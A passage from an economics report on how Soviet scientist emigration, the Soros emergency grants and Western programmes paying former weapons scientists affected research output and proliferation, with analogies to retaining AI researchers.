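The study relies on the two countries having specialized in different fields of mathematics. After the Soviet authorities attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936 for publishing his best results abroad, his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals. They became very strong in some fields and neglected others. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians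 had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

Borjas and Doran first measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern across 63 fields. This overlap is a correlation, which is 0 when the two patterns are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. They then compared how the output of different Americans changed after 1992:

*papers in a year = personal average + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap (from 1992 onwards only)*

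The personal average accounts for some people always publishing more than others. The year effect covers anything that happened to all American mathematicians at once, and the experience effect covers ageing. The remaining term, θ (theta), is the change after 1992 that depends on overlap. If Soviet ideas had helped more than Soviet competition hurt, θ would be positive.

American mathematicians whose research fields overlapped completely with Soviet ones published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those with no overlap, or about 2.2 fewer over seventeen years. Borjas and Doran describe this as a fall of around a third, since the average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that time. Hardly anyone had complete overlap, however, so the harm was large only for a minority. The highest overlap among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and the average thesis supervisor in the data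 had an overlap of only 0.09, which implies a fall of about 3%.

The harm to American mathematicians was greatest for those early in their careers. Young mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to change employer if their university later hired a Soviet émigré, and those who moved usually went to a weaker department. Some stopped publishing altogether. The quarter of Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 10%. Americans who coauthored with an émigré avoided this decline but did not gain, and they may have been unusual to begin with.

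To see what happened to American mathematics as a whole, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers American mathematicians would have published if their careers had followed the pattern of the 1970s and 1980s.

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in between | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
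| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés' papers offset most of the shortfall in Americans' papers, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. A second estimate, which runs to 2008, shows a gain of 284 papers a year, also not statistically significant. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014), Borjas and Doran call the overall effect "mainly distributional", meaning that the United States produced roughly as much mathematics as before, but different people wrote it.

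The émigrés' doctoral students later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even within the same university. Good students may have sought out the émigrés, which would exaggerate the benefit of their teaching. Only about 3% of students had an émigré supervisor. The students of Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields did worse than before, and there were many more of them, so Borjas and Doran's rough calculation gives a small overall loss.

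In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran found that many Americans responded by moving away from fields that received large numbers of émigrés. New doctoral students avoided those fields too. If Soviet methods had made the fields more rewarding to work in, people would probably have moved towards them.

### Fixed posts and growing fields

Borjas and Doran attribute these results to a shortage of jobs and journal space. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in American PhD-granting departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the leading departments. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians get established in America, and all refused. When the number of jobs and journal pages is fixed, an excellent newcomer takes a place that someone else would have had.

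This also weakens the finding that total output did not grow. If journals print a fixed number of pages, the number of papers can hardly rise, even if the mathematics gets much better. Citations are a partial check, and they were about 4% above the expected level, again within the range of chance. But readers' attention is limited too, and the value of a theorem may become clear only decades later.

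*Which Peers Matter* contains a small model that helps to show when the same thing would happen elsewhere. It uses a production function like the one for AI research, with an added benefit from other people's ideas. When the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the number of researchers rises by m per cent, each researcher's productivity changes by:

**(φ − s) × m while resources are fixed, and φ × m once resources have grown by m per cent too**

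Here φ (phi) is the strength of the benefit from other people's ideas, and s is the share of output that comes from posts, equipment and other resources. With invented values of φ = 0.1 and s = 0.3, a 10% rise in the number of researchers lowers each one's productivity by 2% at first. If resources then also grow by 10%, productivity ends up 1% higher than it started. American universities never added the mathematics posts to match, so the harm was at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s.

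Leading AI companies look much more like the second stage. A company whose compute budget grows as fast as OpenAI's can hire a newcomer without dismissing anyone, and AI researchers can publish online without waiting for space in a journal. Newcomers should therefore crowd out existing researchers less in these companies than they did in mathematics. AI researchers also usually work in teams, and according to a VoxEU column on this research, collaboration is what could turn competition for scarce resources into higher total output.

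The analogy with mathematics holds better where chips are scarce. A university with one small cluster of chips, or a country that cannot import more, has a fixed amount of computing power, much like the fixed number of professorships in 1992. A new researcher there has to share the machines with everyone else, and a departure frees computing time for others. If talent and compute are complements, fixed resources reduce each person's productivity by more than the example above suggests. AI companies also keep many of their methods secret, whereas Soviet mathematicians published what they knew, so a newcomer's ideas may benefit one employer without reaching the rest of the country.

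### How Soviet ideas travelled

Emigrants can bring knowledge to a country as well as add to its workforce. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, and when Diaconis asked a visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, the two began to make progress.

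In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli tested whether this happened more generally. She found 809 Russian scientists who began publishing from American addresses between 1992 and 2002, and looked at the papers they had written in the Soviet Union between 1980 and 1990. She matched each paper with a similar one by a scientist who had not moved to the United States, choosing pairs that American scientists had cited at similar rates. She checked whether Americans cited the emigrant's old paper more often after the move, leaving out citations by the emigrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

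Americans cited the emigrants' papers more often, but the increase was small and lasted only a few years. The papers were already old, which would tend to keep the effect small, so the result probably understates how much the emigrants taught people in person. But scientists who were about to move may have been working on topics that Americans were starting to find interesting anyway. Matching papers by their earlier citations reduces this problem without removing it.

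The increase was larger in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics. One possible reason is that laboratory techniques are hard to learn from a paper, whereas a proof can be learned by reading it. That would also help to reconcile Ganguli's results with those of Borjas and Doran, who studied mathematics, where emigrants would have had less to teach in person. A chemist who brings a useful method may help colleagues more than a mathematician does, even if both compete with them for posts.

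Some Soviet ideas would have reached the United States without emigration. Borjas and Doran found that the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990, and that even papers from before the collapse received a larger share. Americans could now telephone Moscow easily, invite visitors and meet Russians at conferences. Opening the border helped spread the work of people who stayed as well as people who left, and Ganguli's comparison measures only the extra effect of moving.

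### Israel

Israel received far more Soviet mathematicians for its size than the United States did. Borjas and Doran counted 122, equal to 12% of the mathematicians already working in Israel, compared with 1.5% in the United States. Israeli mathematicians whose fields overlapped with Soviet ones seem to have published less afterwards, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, which do not include Israel, the losses were larger where more émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians depended more on international journals.

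The mathematicians were a tiny part of the migration to Israel, which had about 4.5 million inhabitants when the migration began. About a million people moved there from the former Soviet Union between 1989 and the early 2000s, many of them engineers. In 1991 the government began to fund technology incubators, partly to help these immigrants develop their ideas, and in 1993 it put $100 million into Yozma, a programme to attract foreign venture capital. Israel's technology industry grew very quickly afterwards.

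The engineers very probably contributed to this growth, but it is hard to say how much, because they arrived just before a worldwide boom in telecommunications and internet companies, and Israel already had strong universities and a defence industry that employed many engineers. The new venture capital also mattered, since engineers without an employer or an investor could easily end up doing unskilled work, as many of the immigrants did at first. Israel's technology companies could expand as skilled people arrived, unlike American mathematics departments.

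## The Soros grants to Soviet scientists, 1993 to 1996

On 9 December 1992 George Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to support science in the former Soviet Union. A senior physicist in Russia then earned about $12 a month, less than a bus driver, according to Physics Today's *Soros Fund Launches 'Noah's Ark' with $100 Million for Science in FSU*. Soros said his gift equaled 20% of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate of the time. He wanted to keep good scientists at work and hoped that Western governments would add money.

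### What the foundation paid for

Soros set up the International Science Foundation to distribute the grants. It paid scientists directly, bypassing the institute directors who had controlled Soviet research funds. An institute could receive at most 15% on top of a research grant, for costs such as heating.

The first payments were emergency grants of $500 in cash. The foundation had planned 6,000 or 7,000 of them but made more than 28,000. Dezhina and Graham count 20,763. Russia then had 116,391 researchers in the natural sciences. The emergency grants cost about $14 million, roughly a ninth of the $130 million the foundation spent between 1993 and 1996.

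Much more went to research projects. Scientists submitted 11,000 proposals, and more than 200 American and European scientists helped judge them. According to Webb's *Societies Aid In Large-Scale Effort To Support Russian Science*, the foundation expected to fund about 900 of them, for a total of $45 million to $50 million. It also paid for foreign journals and travel to conferences. In 1994 and 1995, its spending equaled about 13% of Russia's own spending on basic research.

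Soros said he would give more money only if governments contributed too. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, refused, saying that American aid should be a last resort for projects that mattered to the American government (*U.S. Will Not Fund Soros Project*, The Moscow Times). Russia promised $12.5 million, which Soros agreed to match.

Other Western donors preferred to run their own programmes, some of them for weapons scientists. The European Commission created an agency, INTAS, with a budget of $27 million. Pokrovsky and Dickson (1994) reported in *Soros foundation offers its help free to other agencies* that INTAS had reservations about using the foundation's network to get money and equipment to Russian scientists. Soros had always meant his grants as a stopgap, and he cut the foundation back when no permanent donor took over, as Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of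 His International Science Foundation*. The foundation closed in 1996.

### Comparing scientists on either side of a cut-off

Ganguli studied the effects of the emergency grants in a 2011 draft, *Saving Soviet Science*, and in a 2017 article with the same title. The detailed estimates used here come from the draft. She could not simply compare recipients with everyone else, because the foundation had picked people who were already publishing and who would probably have published more than others even without a grant.

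A regression discontinuity study avoids this problem by comparing people just above and just below an eligibility line. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 50 in an exam. Applicants who score 49 and 50 are almost equally good, but only those who score 50 get the money. If their later results differ sharply, the scholarship is the likely reason. The comparison fails if applicants can adjust their scores to get over the line, or if something else changes at 50.

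Soros wanted the money paid out fast, so the foundation used a simple rule. Applicants had to have published three articles since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. They also had to declare that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and would spend most of 1993 on research. Every applicant who met these conditions received $500, and nobody checked how they spent it.

Ganguli compared scientists by the dates of their articles rather than the number, because someone with three articles has published 50% more than someone with two, and those two groups are not very alike. A physicist who published one article in 1988 and two in 1992 would have qualified, while one who published the same number but had the first appear in 1987 would have missed the cutoff by a year, and neither could have known in 1987 that the date would matter.

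Crossing the line did not guarantee a grant, because many eligible scientists never applied. The surviving records are also imperfect. Among scientists whose first article dated from 1988, 26% appear as recipients, compared with 11% of those whose first article dated from 1987. Economists call this a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, and it needs one more step:

*effect of a grant = difference in the outcome at the line ÷ difference in the share who received a grant*

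For example, 55.4% of the scientists just above the line were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, compared with 49.5% of those just below it, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. But being above the line raised the share of scientists who received a grant by only 14.8 percentage points. If the grants caused the whole difference in publishing, they raised the chance of still publishing by about 40 percentage points (5.9 ÷ 14.8) for the scientists who received one because they were above the line.

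Ganguli's main estimates apply the same reasoning to 2,602 scientists over a wider range of years. The groups on either side of the line had begun publishing at about the same time and had written about four papers each by 1986, although more of the eligible group lived in Russia. As a further check, she drew a similar line among scientists with four articles, all of whom qualified, and found no jump in their later publications at that line.

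### More papers and longer careers

| Outcome | Scientists just below the line | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Published at all, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points (not significant) |
| Published at all, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Moved abroad, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not significant) |

A grant more than doubled a scientist's output, adding almost five papers over nine years. Ganguli estimates the cost at about $100 per extra paper. The effect peaked around 1999 and 2000 and had mostly faded by 2005.

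The grants' effect on staying in science appeared late, possibly because people who had left research in 1993 or 1994 were still publishing work they had finished earlier. The Conversation's *Ukrainian science is struggling, threatening long-term economic recovery* similarly reports that scientists without grants were 40% less likely to be doing research ten years later.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, because the method multiplies small differences between the groups by about seven. If spelling differences hid some recipients in the records, the true effect per grant was probably smaller. Ganguli also compared the scientists within a year of the line without scaling up for the people who never received a grant. In this comparison, eligibility raised the publication rate by about 20%, a result barely distinguishable from chance, and had no clear overall effect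 on staying in science.

The doubling also applies only to scientists near the eligibility cutoff, who published less than most recipients. For the strongest scientists, the foundation had a second emergency grant of $1,000, which about 2,000 team leaders could divide among their colleagues. Ganguli matched 1,027 of these leaders with similar scientists who did not receive the team grant, and found that the leaders published about 8% more. The grant made no difference to whether they stayed in science, but about 85% of the comparison group were still publishing in the mid-1990s without it.

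### Emigration

In this study, staying in science means continuing to publish anywhere in the world, so a chemist who moved to Boston and kept publishing counts as having stayed. Ganguli therefore measured emigration separately, by looking for foreign addresses on later papers. This method misses emigrants who gave up research.

A $500 grant might have reduced emigration by supporting scientists who would otherwise have had to leave, or increased it by paying for a visa and a plane ticket. Ganguli found no statistically significant effect across the former Soviet Union as a whole. In Moscow, where the embassies and the main international airport made leaving easier, the grants appeared to reduce emigration by 32 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe, because only about a tenth of the scientists near the eligibility cutoff who kept publishing ever appeared at a foreign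 address. The direct comparison found no clear effect in Moscow or elsewhere.

The team grants seem to have increased emigration. About 21% of the leaders who received one and kept publishing later moved abroad, compared with 16% of their matches. Ganguli suggests the money kept these scientists productive long enough for a foreign job to come up. Matching is weaker evidence than a cut-off because the two groups may have differed in ways the records do not capture, such as how well foreign colleagues knew them.

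In 1995 almost a quarter of the recipients who answered a survey thought the foundation's programmes prevented brain drain. By 1998 nearly all thought the foundation could not solve the problem and had at most delayed some departures. Dezhina and Graham report that recipients gave two reasons, that the grants were too small to buy expensive equipment and that they lasted no more than two years.

The evidence that the grants reduced the internal brain drain is therefore much better than the evidence that they reduced emigration. The internal brain drain also took more people than emigration did.

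### Why $500 made a difference

In 1993, $500 was about a year's salary for a scientist. The average Russian wage was about $26 a month, and some scientists received far less or nothing. The grant was also in dollars, which kept their value while inflation wiped out savings in roubles.

The Soviet state had already paid for the expensive parts of research, training the scientists and building the laboratories. Many of the scientists wanted to continue their work if they could afford to eat. Ganguli concludes that research funding brings high returns when it is scarce relative to the number of skilled people. Studies of grants in richer countries have found much smaller effects, partly because a scientist who fails to get one grant can often find another.

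The reason one year's pay still mattered nine years later is less clear. Scientists who leave research even briefly can find it hard to return, and a chemist who wrote to thank Soros said that any interruption would damage future work. A grant from abroad may also have improved a scientist's reputation or signalled that more funding would follow. Ganguli cannot separate these explanations. If the emergency grants helped people win the foundation's much larger project grants, the real cost per paper was higher than $100.

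Ganguli found that the grants had no significant effect on whether scientists in Moscow stayed in science. Elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, they raised the share still publishing in 1994 to 1997 by 38 percentage points. Moscow had higher wages, more jobs outside science and more sources of research money, so the difference is some evidence that outside options mattered.

### Would it work for AI researchers?

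AI researchers are more like the Moscow scientists, with much better alternatives. Suppose a researcher earns $20,000 at home, has an offer of $200,000 abroad, and would stay for half the foreign salary. A grant would have to add $80,000 a year, four times the researcher's current salary, for as long as such offers continued. A one-time payment of a year's salary would change very little.

Compute is the other difficulty. The emergency grants bought almost no equipment, so they depended on existing laboratories. A mathematician could use the money immediately to keep working, but an AI researcher without chips might still be unable to run a useful experiment. The International Science Foundation's total spending over four years was less than 3% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. In a country that has lost its chips, some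 of the money might do more good if it were spent on computing time instead of salaries.

Small grants could work well after a sudden collapse in pay if data centres were still running and foreign employers were not hiring most of the people affected. Many engineers who adapt open-weight models for local use might be in that position. A fund would need a different eligibility rule to reach them, since much of their work never appears in journals. Keeping them could preserve a country's ability to use AI, but it would do less to help the country develop frontier models.

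## Programmes that paid weapons scientists to stay, 1992 to 2015

Soros paid Soviet scientists so that good research would continue. Western governments paid weapons scientists for a narrower reason, to stop people who understood nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them, from working for states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. A warhead physicist who moved to California or became an accountant in Moscow was a loss to Russian science, but the American government had little reason to mind. These programmes should therefore be judged by whether weapons knowledge spread, not by how much Russian capability survived.

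The fear that weapons scientists would leave had good grounds. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a 1991 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that about 60,000 Soviet weapons experts might be open to recruitment. Many lived in closed cities that appeared on no map. Tikhonov (2001) surveyed five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. According to RFE/RL, 62% of the workers there earned less than $50 a month, and more than half of the scientists said they had to take a second job. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design institutes, killed himself. His staff had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to *From Crisis to Transition*, a study of Russian nuclear physicists.

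### How the programmes worked

The US secretary of state, James Baker, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced the main programme in Moscow on 17 February 1992 (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). That November, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). It began work in March 1994, but only provisionally, because the Russian parliament had not ratified the agreement (NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*).

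Scientists at a former weapons institute started a project by proposing civilian research. Several American agencies reviewed the proposals that the United States might fund, screening out anything that could support weapons development and judging the quality of the science. They favoured teams made up mostly of senior weapons scientists, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The centre then paid the scientists tax-free into their personal bank accounts, so that neither the institute's director nor the Russian treasury could take a share. The scientists earned the money by doing agreed work and reporting on it, so the funders could also regularly see what they were doing.

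By the end of 2012 the centre had put $868 million into 2,764 projects, according to ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). About $541 million of that went to 75,180 scientists as personal grants. Four-fifths of them were in Russia, where the average was about $7,000 each, or almost twelve years' pay for a worker on $50 a month. Some recipients took part for many years and others for a few months.

The European Union gave $243 million and the US government $225 million through the centre's regular budget. Government agencies and companies could also fund their own projects as "partners", and most of that money was American. Across both routes, American sources supplied about half the money. The largest fields were the environment and biotechnology, while information and communications received only about 3%.

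In 1993 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to create a counterpart, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which paid individual scientists in much the same way.

The US Energy Department ran a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, from 1994. At first it funded quick collaborations between American national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, and former Soviet weapons institutes. Later it required an American company to join each project and match the department's contribution with money, staff time or equipment. The department hoped the companies would eventually create permanent civilian jobs. By 2007 the department had spent about $309 million on the programme and reported supporting more than 16,770 people at about 200 institutes.

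Early on, much of this money stayed in the United States. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a summary of GAO's first audit of the programme in 1999, puts the amount that stayed at 63%. Congress then limited the national laboratories' share to 35%. The rest still reached scientists slowly, because up to seven offices handled each payment. At 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed for its 2007 audit, scientists reported waiting between three months and a year for money they had earned.

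The Energy Department's other programme, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, ran from 1998 to 2006. It tried to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It ended when the agreement between the two governments expired.

The programmes' totals overlap because the Energy Department sent some of its payments through the centres in Moscow and Ukraine. Adding up the totals would count some money and some scientists twice.

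### What scientists said they would do

For a decade, almost nobody checked whether the grants changed scientists' minds. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, published a survey in the journal International Security in which a fifth of Russian scientists said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. Ball had presented the detailed figures in December 2004 in a lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

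The survey covered more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. Among the grant recipients, 12% said they were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of the others. These rates imply about 18.5% overall, but the lecture gave 21%, so the figures are probably approximate. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants.

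With about 300 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 13 percentage points. If the grants caused the whole gap, giving the ISTC's average of $7,000 to 100 scientists would have cost $700,000 and left 13 fewer of them willing to go, or about $54,000 for each scientist dissuaded. That would be very cheap if even one of the 13 would otherwise have helped to build a bomb.

But the grants may not have caused the whole gap. Western reviewers chose the recipients, who were presumably better known abroad and more likely to have other offers. Scientists with Western contacts had less reason to consider working in Iran, with or without a grant. Failed applicants would be the best available comparison group, since they had also wanted Western money, but the lecture combined them with people who had never applied. There were only about 70 failed applicants, too few for a precise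 estimate.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. A scientist might say yes to a hypothetical move without ever looking for a job in Syria, and one who was negotiating with a foreign embassy would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. The American State Department, which helped fund the ISTC, paid for the survey, and Ball worked at a national laboratory that took part in the Energy Department's programme.

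More seriously, Russia's nuclear ministry refused to let the interviewers into its institutes, so the sample left out the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Scientists who had done weapons-related research elsewhere were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, but warhead designers might have answered differently.

### Whom the money reached

GAO's 2007 audit found that much of the Energy Department's money had gone to people who were not weapons scientists. To get paid, participants had to declare whether they had experience with weapons of mass destruction. In the 97 projects for which the auditors had complete payment records, more than half declared none.

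| Declared weapons experience | People paid | Total paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 2,981 | $15.0 million | $5,000 |
| None | 3,472 | $10.1 million | $2,900 |
| All participants | 6,453 | $25.1 million | $3,900 |

Under the department's rules, at least 60% of a project's participants should have worked on Soviet weapons, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Officials had reviewed a list of 18 people for a Ukrainian project to develop straw-burning boilers, but the project later paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the list. The department cancelled another project, on microorganisms, after its Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons.

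The Energy Department disputed the main finding, replying that financial records for all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. It also argued that asking scientists about secret work was unreliable, and that projects sometimes needed younger people to become successful enough to attract the older weapons scientists.

The department's reply is partly persuasive, because the 97 projects were not a random sample and Russian scientists had good reason not to tell foreigners about secret work. But institutes also had a reason to exaggerate their weapons experience, since it qualified them for money. Neither incentive affects birth dates, which show that about 15% of the people paid were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. The department gave no figures for the share of weapons scientists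 across all its projects, so GAO's count is the better evidence that many payments went to people who were not weapons scientists.

The programme's record on jobs was also doubtful. The department reported 2,790 new private-sector jobs, but about a third were part-time. The department also relied on companies and institutes to count the jobs honestly. One institute credited with 350 jobs could confirm only 160. The department replied that the auditors had declined the institute's offer of further documents and that it had since confirmed the original number.

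Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes told GAO that the programme money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have gone to the United States or western Europe. Leaders of Russian biological institutes likewise said that ISTC money had helped them survive the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). Both groups wanted the money to continue, so their testimony is weaker evidence than Ganguli's comparison of scientists on either side of the Soros cut-off. Still, it suggests that the programmes slowed the ordinary brain drain to the West, though this was not their aim.

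American critics saw this as a reason to stop. John Dingell, who chaired a committee in the House of Representatives, said the audit raised the question of whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists (Bellona, 2008). *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* (Arnaudo) reported that some of the institutes also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. In 2011, three years before Russia annexed Crimea, the retired American general Kevin Ryan said he thought Russia's military institutes posed little threat, because the two countries had disagreements but were "not on the verge of war".

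### Russia's withdrawal, and the programmes in Iraq and Libya

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC, without giving a reason. By then Russia's economy was growing quickly on oil money, and the country could pay its scientists. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes in GAO's audit had said that salaries arrived regularly and that scientists were unlikely to move to countries of concern. "The mission has been accomplished," Russia's ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, said in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*.

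Russia also withdrew because its government increasingly found foreign aid embarrassing and its security services worried that joint projects gave foreigners a way to spy. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that Russian officials disliked the centre's tax-free status, and that Rosatom, the state nuclear company that coordinated Russia's part, now had commercial business to pursue. Scientists still supported the centre but had little political influence. The Moscow office closed after 15 July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

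Russia's economic recovery made a scientist's normal job pay enough to live on, which the grants could do only temporarily. The Energy Department had never decided when a country or institute should stop receiving help. In 2007 it was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without it.

The Energy Department had meanwhile extended its programme to Iraq and Libya. From 2004 it approved 29 Iraqi projects on subjects such as radon and salt-tolerant wheat, and by May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million on its work there. The projects were short because of the violence, and most had no commercial future. In Libya, the department thought about 200 scientists had dangerous knowledge, but the Libyan government had promised to keep paying them. American officials therefore concentrated on converting weapons sites to civilian work, such as desalination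 research. Of the $934,000 the department had spent on Libya by May 2007, only about $24,000 went to Libya itself.

Iraq and Libya had different needs from those of Russia in 1994. Research funding could do little about the danger of living in Baghdad, and pay was not the main problem in Libya because the state still had money. The Russian model depended on a working institute, a safe place to live and a government too poor to pay its own staff.

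### The known attempts to recruit

The largest known attempt by weapons scientists to emigrate came before the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) had paid anyone. In late 1992, Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists and their relatives at a Moscow airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. Many of the specialists came from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which designed missiles for Soviet submarines. They had lost most of their income at home, and North Korea had promised them far higher pay.

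The case of Vyacheslav Danilenko is less clear. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. His official task was to help Iran make microscopic diamonds with explosives, but he had also lectured on the physics of explosions. The agency did not name him, but journalists soon identified him as Danilenko, who had spent three decades at the weapons institute that Nechai directed. The diamond technique interested the inspectors because a nuclear bomb also needs precisely timed explosives, to compress its core. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

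Biological weapons scientists attracted less documented interest. About 300 former employees of Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nobody knew how many had gone to hostile states. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Biopreparat institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a small Russian republic, and reportedly received no response.

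Scientists who stayed at home could still pass their knowledge to other countries. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a "brain drain through training", in which institutes in the former Soviet Union taught foreign students about weapons and missiles. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant to a Russian professor might have made such teaching less tempting, but could not have prevented it.

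### Why so few scientists went

Few defections have come to light, although tens of thousands of people had useful knowledge. Some may have escaped notice, since Danilenko's work in Iran became public about nine years after he left. But a large group of Russian specialists in a foreign weapons programme would have been hard to hide for three decades, so the true number is probably small.

Western grants cannot be the whole reason scientists stayed. Russian science lost much of its funding in 1992, and the ISTC did not open until March 1994. Apart from the Soros grants, most scientists got through those first two years without much Western help, yet there is no evidence of a mass departure to hostile states. The known attempt from that period failed because security officers were waiting at the airport. Ball and Gerber's survey also found that three-quarters of the scientists without Western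 grants were unwilling to go.

State surveillance is the best-supported alternative explanation. The security services had watched weapons scientists for decades, and a 1996 law let the government bar anyone who had known state secrets from travelling abroad for years. The grants may have helped the security services, because scientists who stayed at closed institutes to earn them were easier to watch than colleagues who had left to find work elsewhere. But the state was weak and corrupt in the 1990s and failed to stop a great deal of smuggling, so it would probably have struggled to stop thousands of scientists who were determined to leave.

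Scientists in the survey expressed a strong sense of national duty, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. They may have overstated these views to interviewers, but patriotism would help to explain why so few people tried to leave even when they were very poor. Older scientists were less willing to go than younger ones. Homes and families in Russia could explain this, but older people also had fewer working years in which to profit from a move. There is little direct evidence on whether family ties kept people in Russia, and the specialists who set off for North Korea took their families with them.

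Weak demand must also have kept the numbers down. Iran or North Korea could use only a limited number of foreign experts, because a bomb designer is of little use without enriched uranium, machine tools and local engineers. Scientists and equipment are complements, as Qian Xuesen and state funding were in China. But a well-funded programme might need only one expert on a difficult step, so even small numbers could be dangerous.

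GAO concluded in *Programs Designed to Reduce the Threat Posed by Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) that it was hard to prove the American programmes were stopping the spread of knowledge, and it still is. Most plausibly, the grants made some scientists less open to offers, while surveillance, loyalty and a lack of buyers would have kept most of the others away from hostile states anyway.

### Weapons scientists and AI researchers

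A government that wants to keep its AI researchers usually has a different aim from these programmes, because it loses capability even if the researchers move to a friendly country. The relevant evidence for such a government is the institute directors' claim that the grants helped them keep young staff, rather than the small number of scientists who went to Iran.

Competition for AI researchers is also much stronger. Working for North Korea was illegal, secret and unpleasant, so a modest grant only had to be more attractive than that. An AI researcher can legally take a well-paid job with a private company in London or San Francisco. If keeping one researcher at home took an extra $80,000 a year, the total the ISTC paid to 75,180 scientists over 18 years would keep about 375 researchers for the same period, before adjusting for inflation. The Energy Department had this problem on a small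 scale when it paid a Russian institute to develop pattern-recognition software. The $740,000 project fell more than six months behind schedule, mostly because key people left for better-paid jobs elsewhere.

Choosing whom to pay would also be harder with AI researchers. Soviet weapons scientists worked at a known set of state institutes, yet American officials still could not establish which of the institutes' staff had worked on weapons. AI engineers work for banks, start-ups, universities and internet companies, and many programmers could plausibly call themselves AI researchers to get a grant. Employers can see who is good, but a private employer may also spend a subsidy on people who would have stayed without it.

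If the aim is to stop knowledge from spreading, as it was with weapons, grants to AI researchers would achieve less. Warhead designs were secret, so hiring a designer was one of the few ways to learn about them. AI researchers have published many of their methods, although companies keep the newest ones secret. A professor in St Petersburg trained Iranian students without emigrating, and an AI engineer, who can advise a foreign client over the internet, has even less need to leave.

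The security controls that kept weapons scientists from leaving are hard to apply at private companies. Russia could restrict its bomb designers because they had worked for the state and knew its secrets. Most AI engineers have never known a state secret, although China has begun to restrict travel for some of them anyway.

Paying researchers directly is the easiest part of the model for a government to copy, but like the Soros grants, it would help only those who still had the equipment they needed.

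## Talent, compute and money in AI research since 2012

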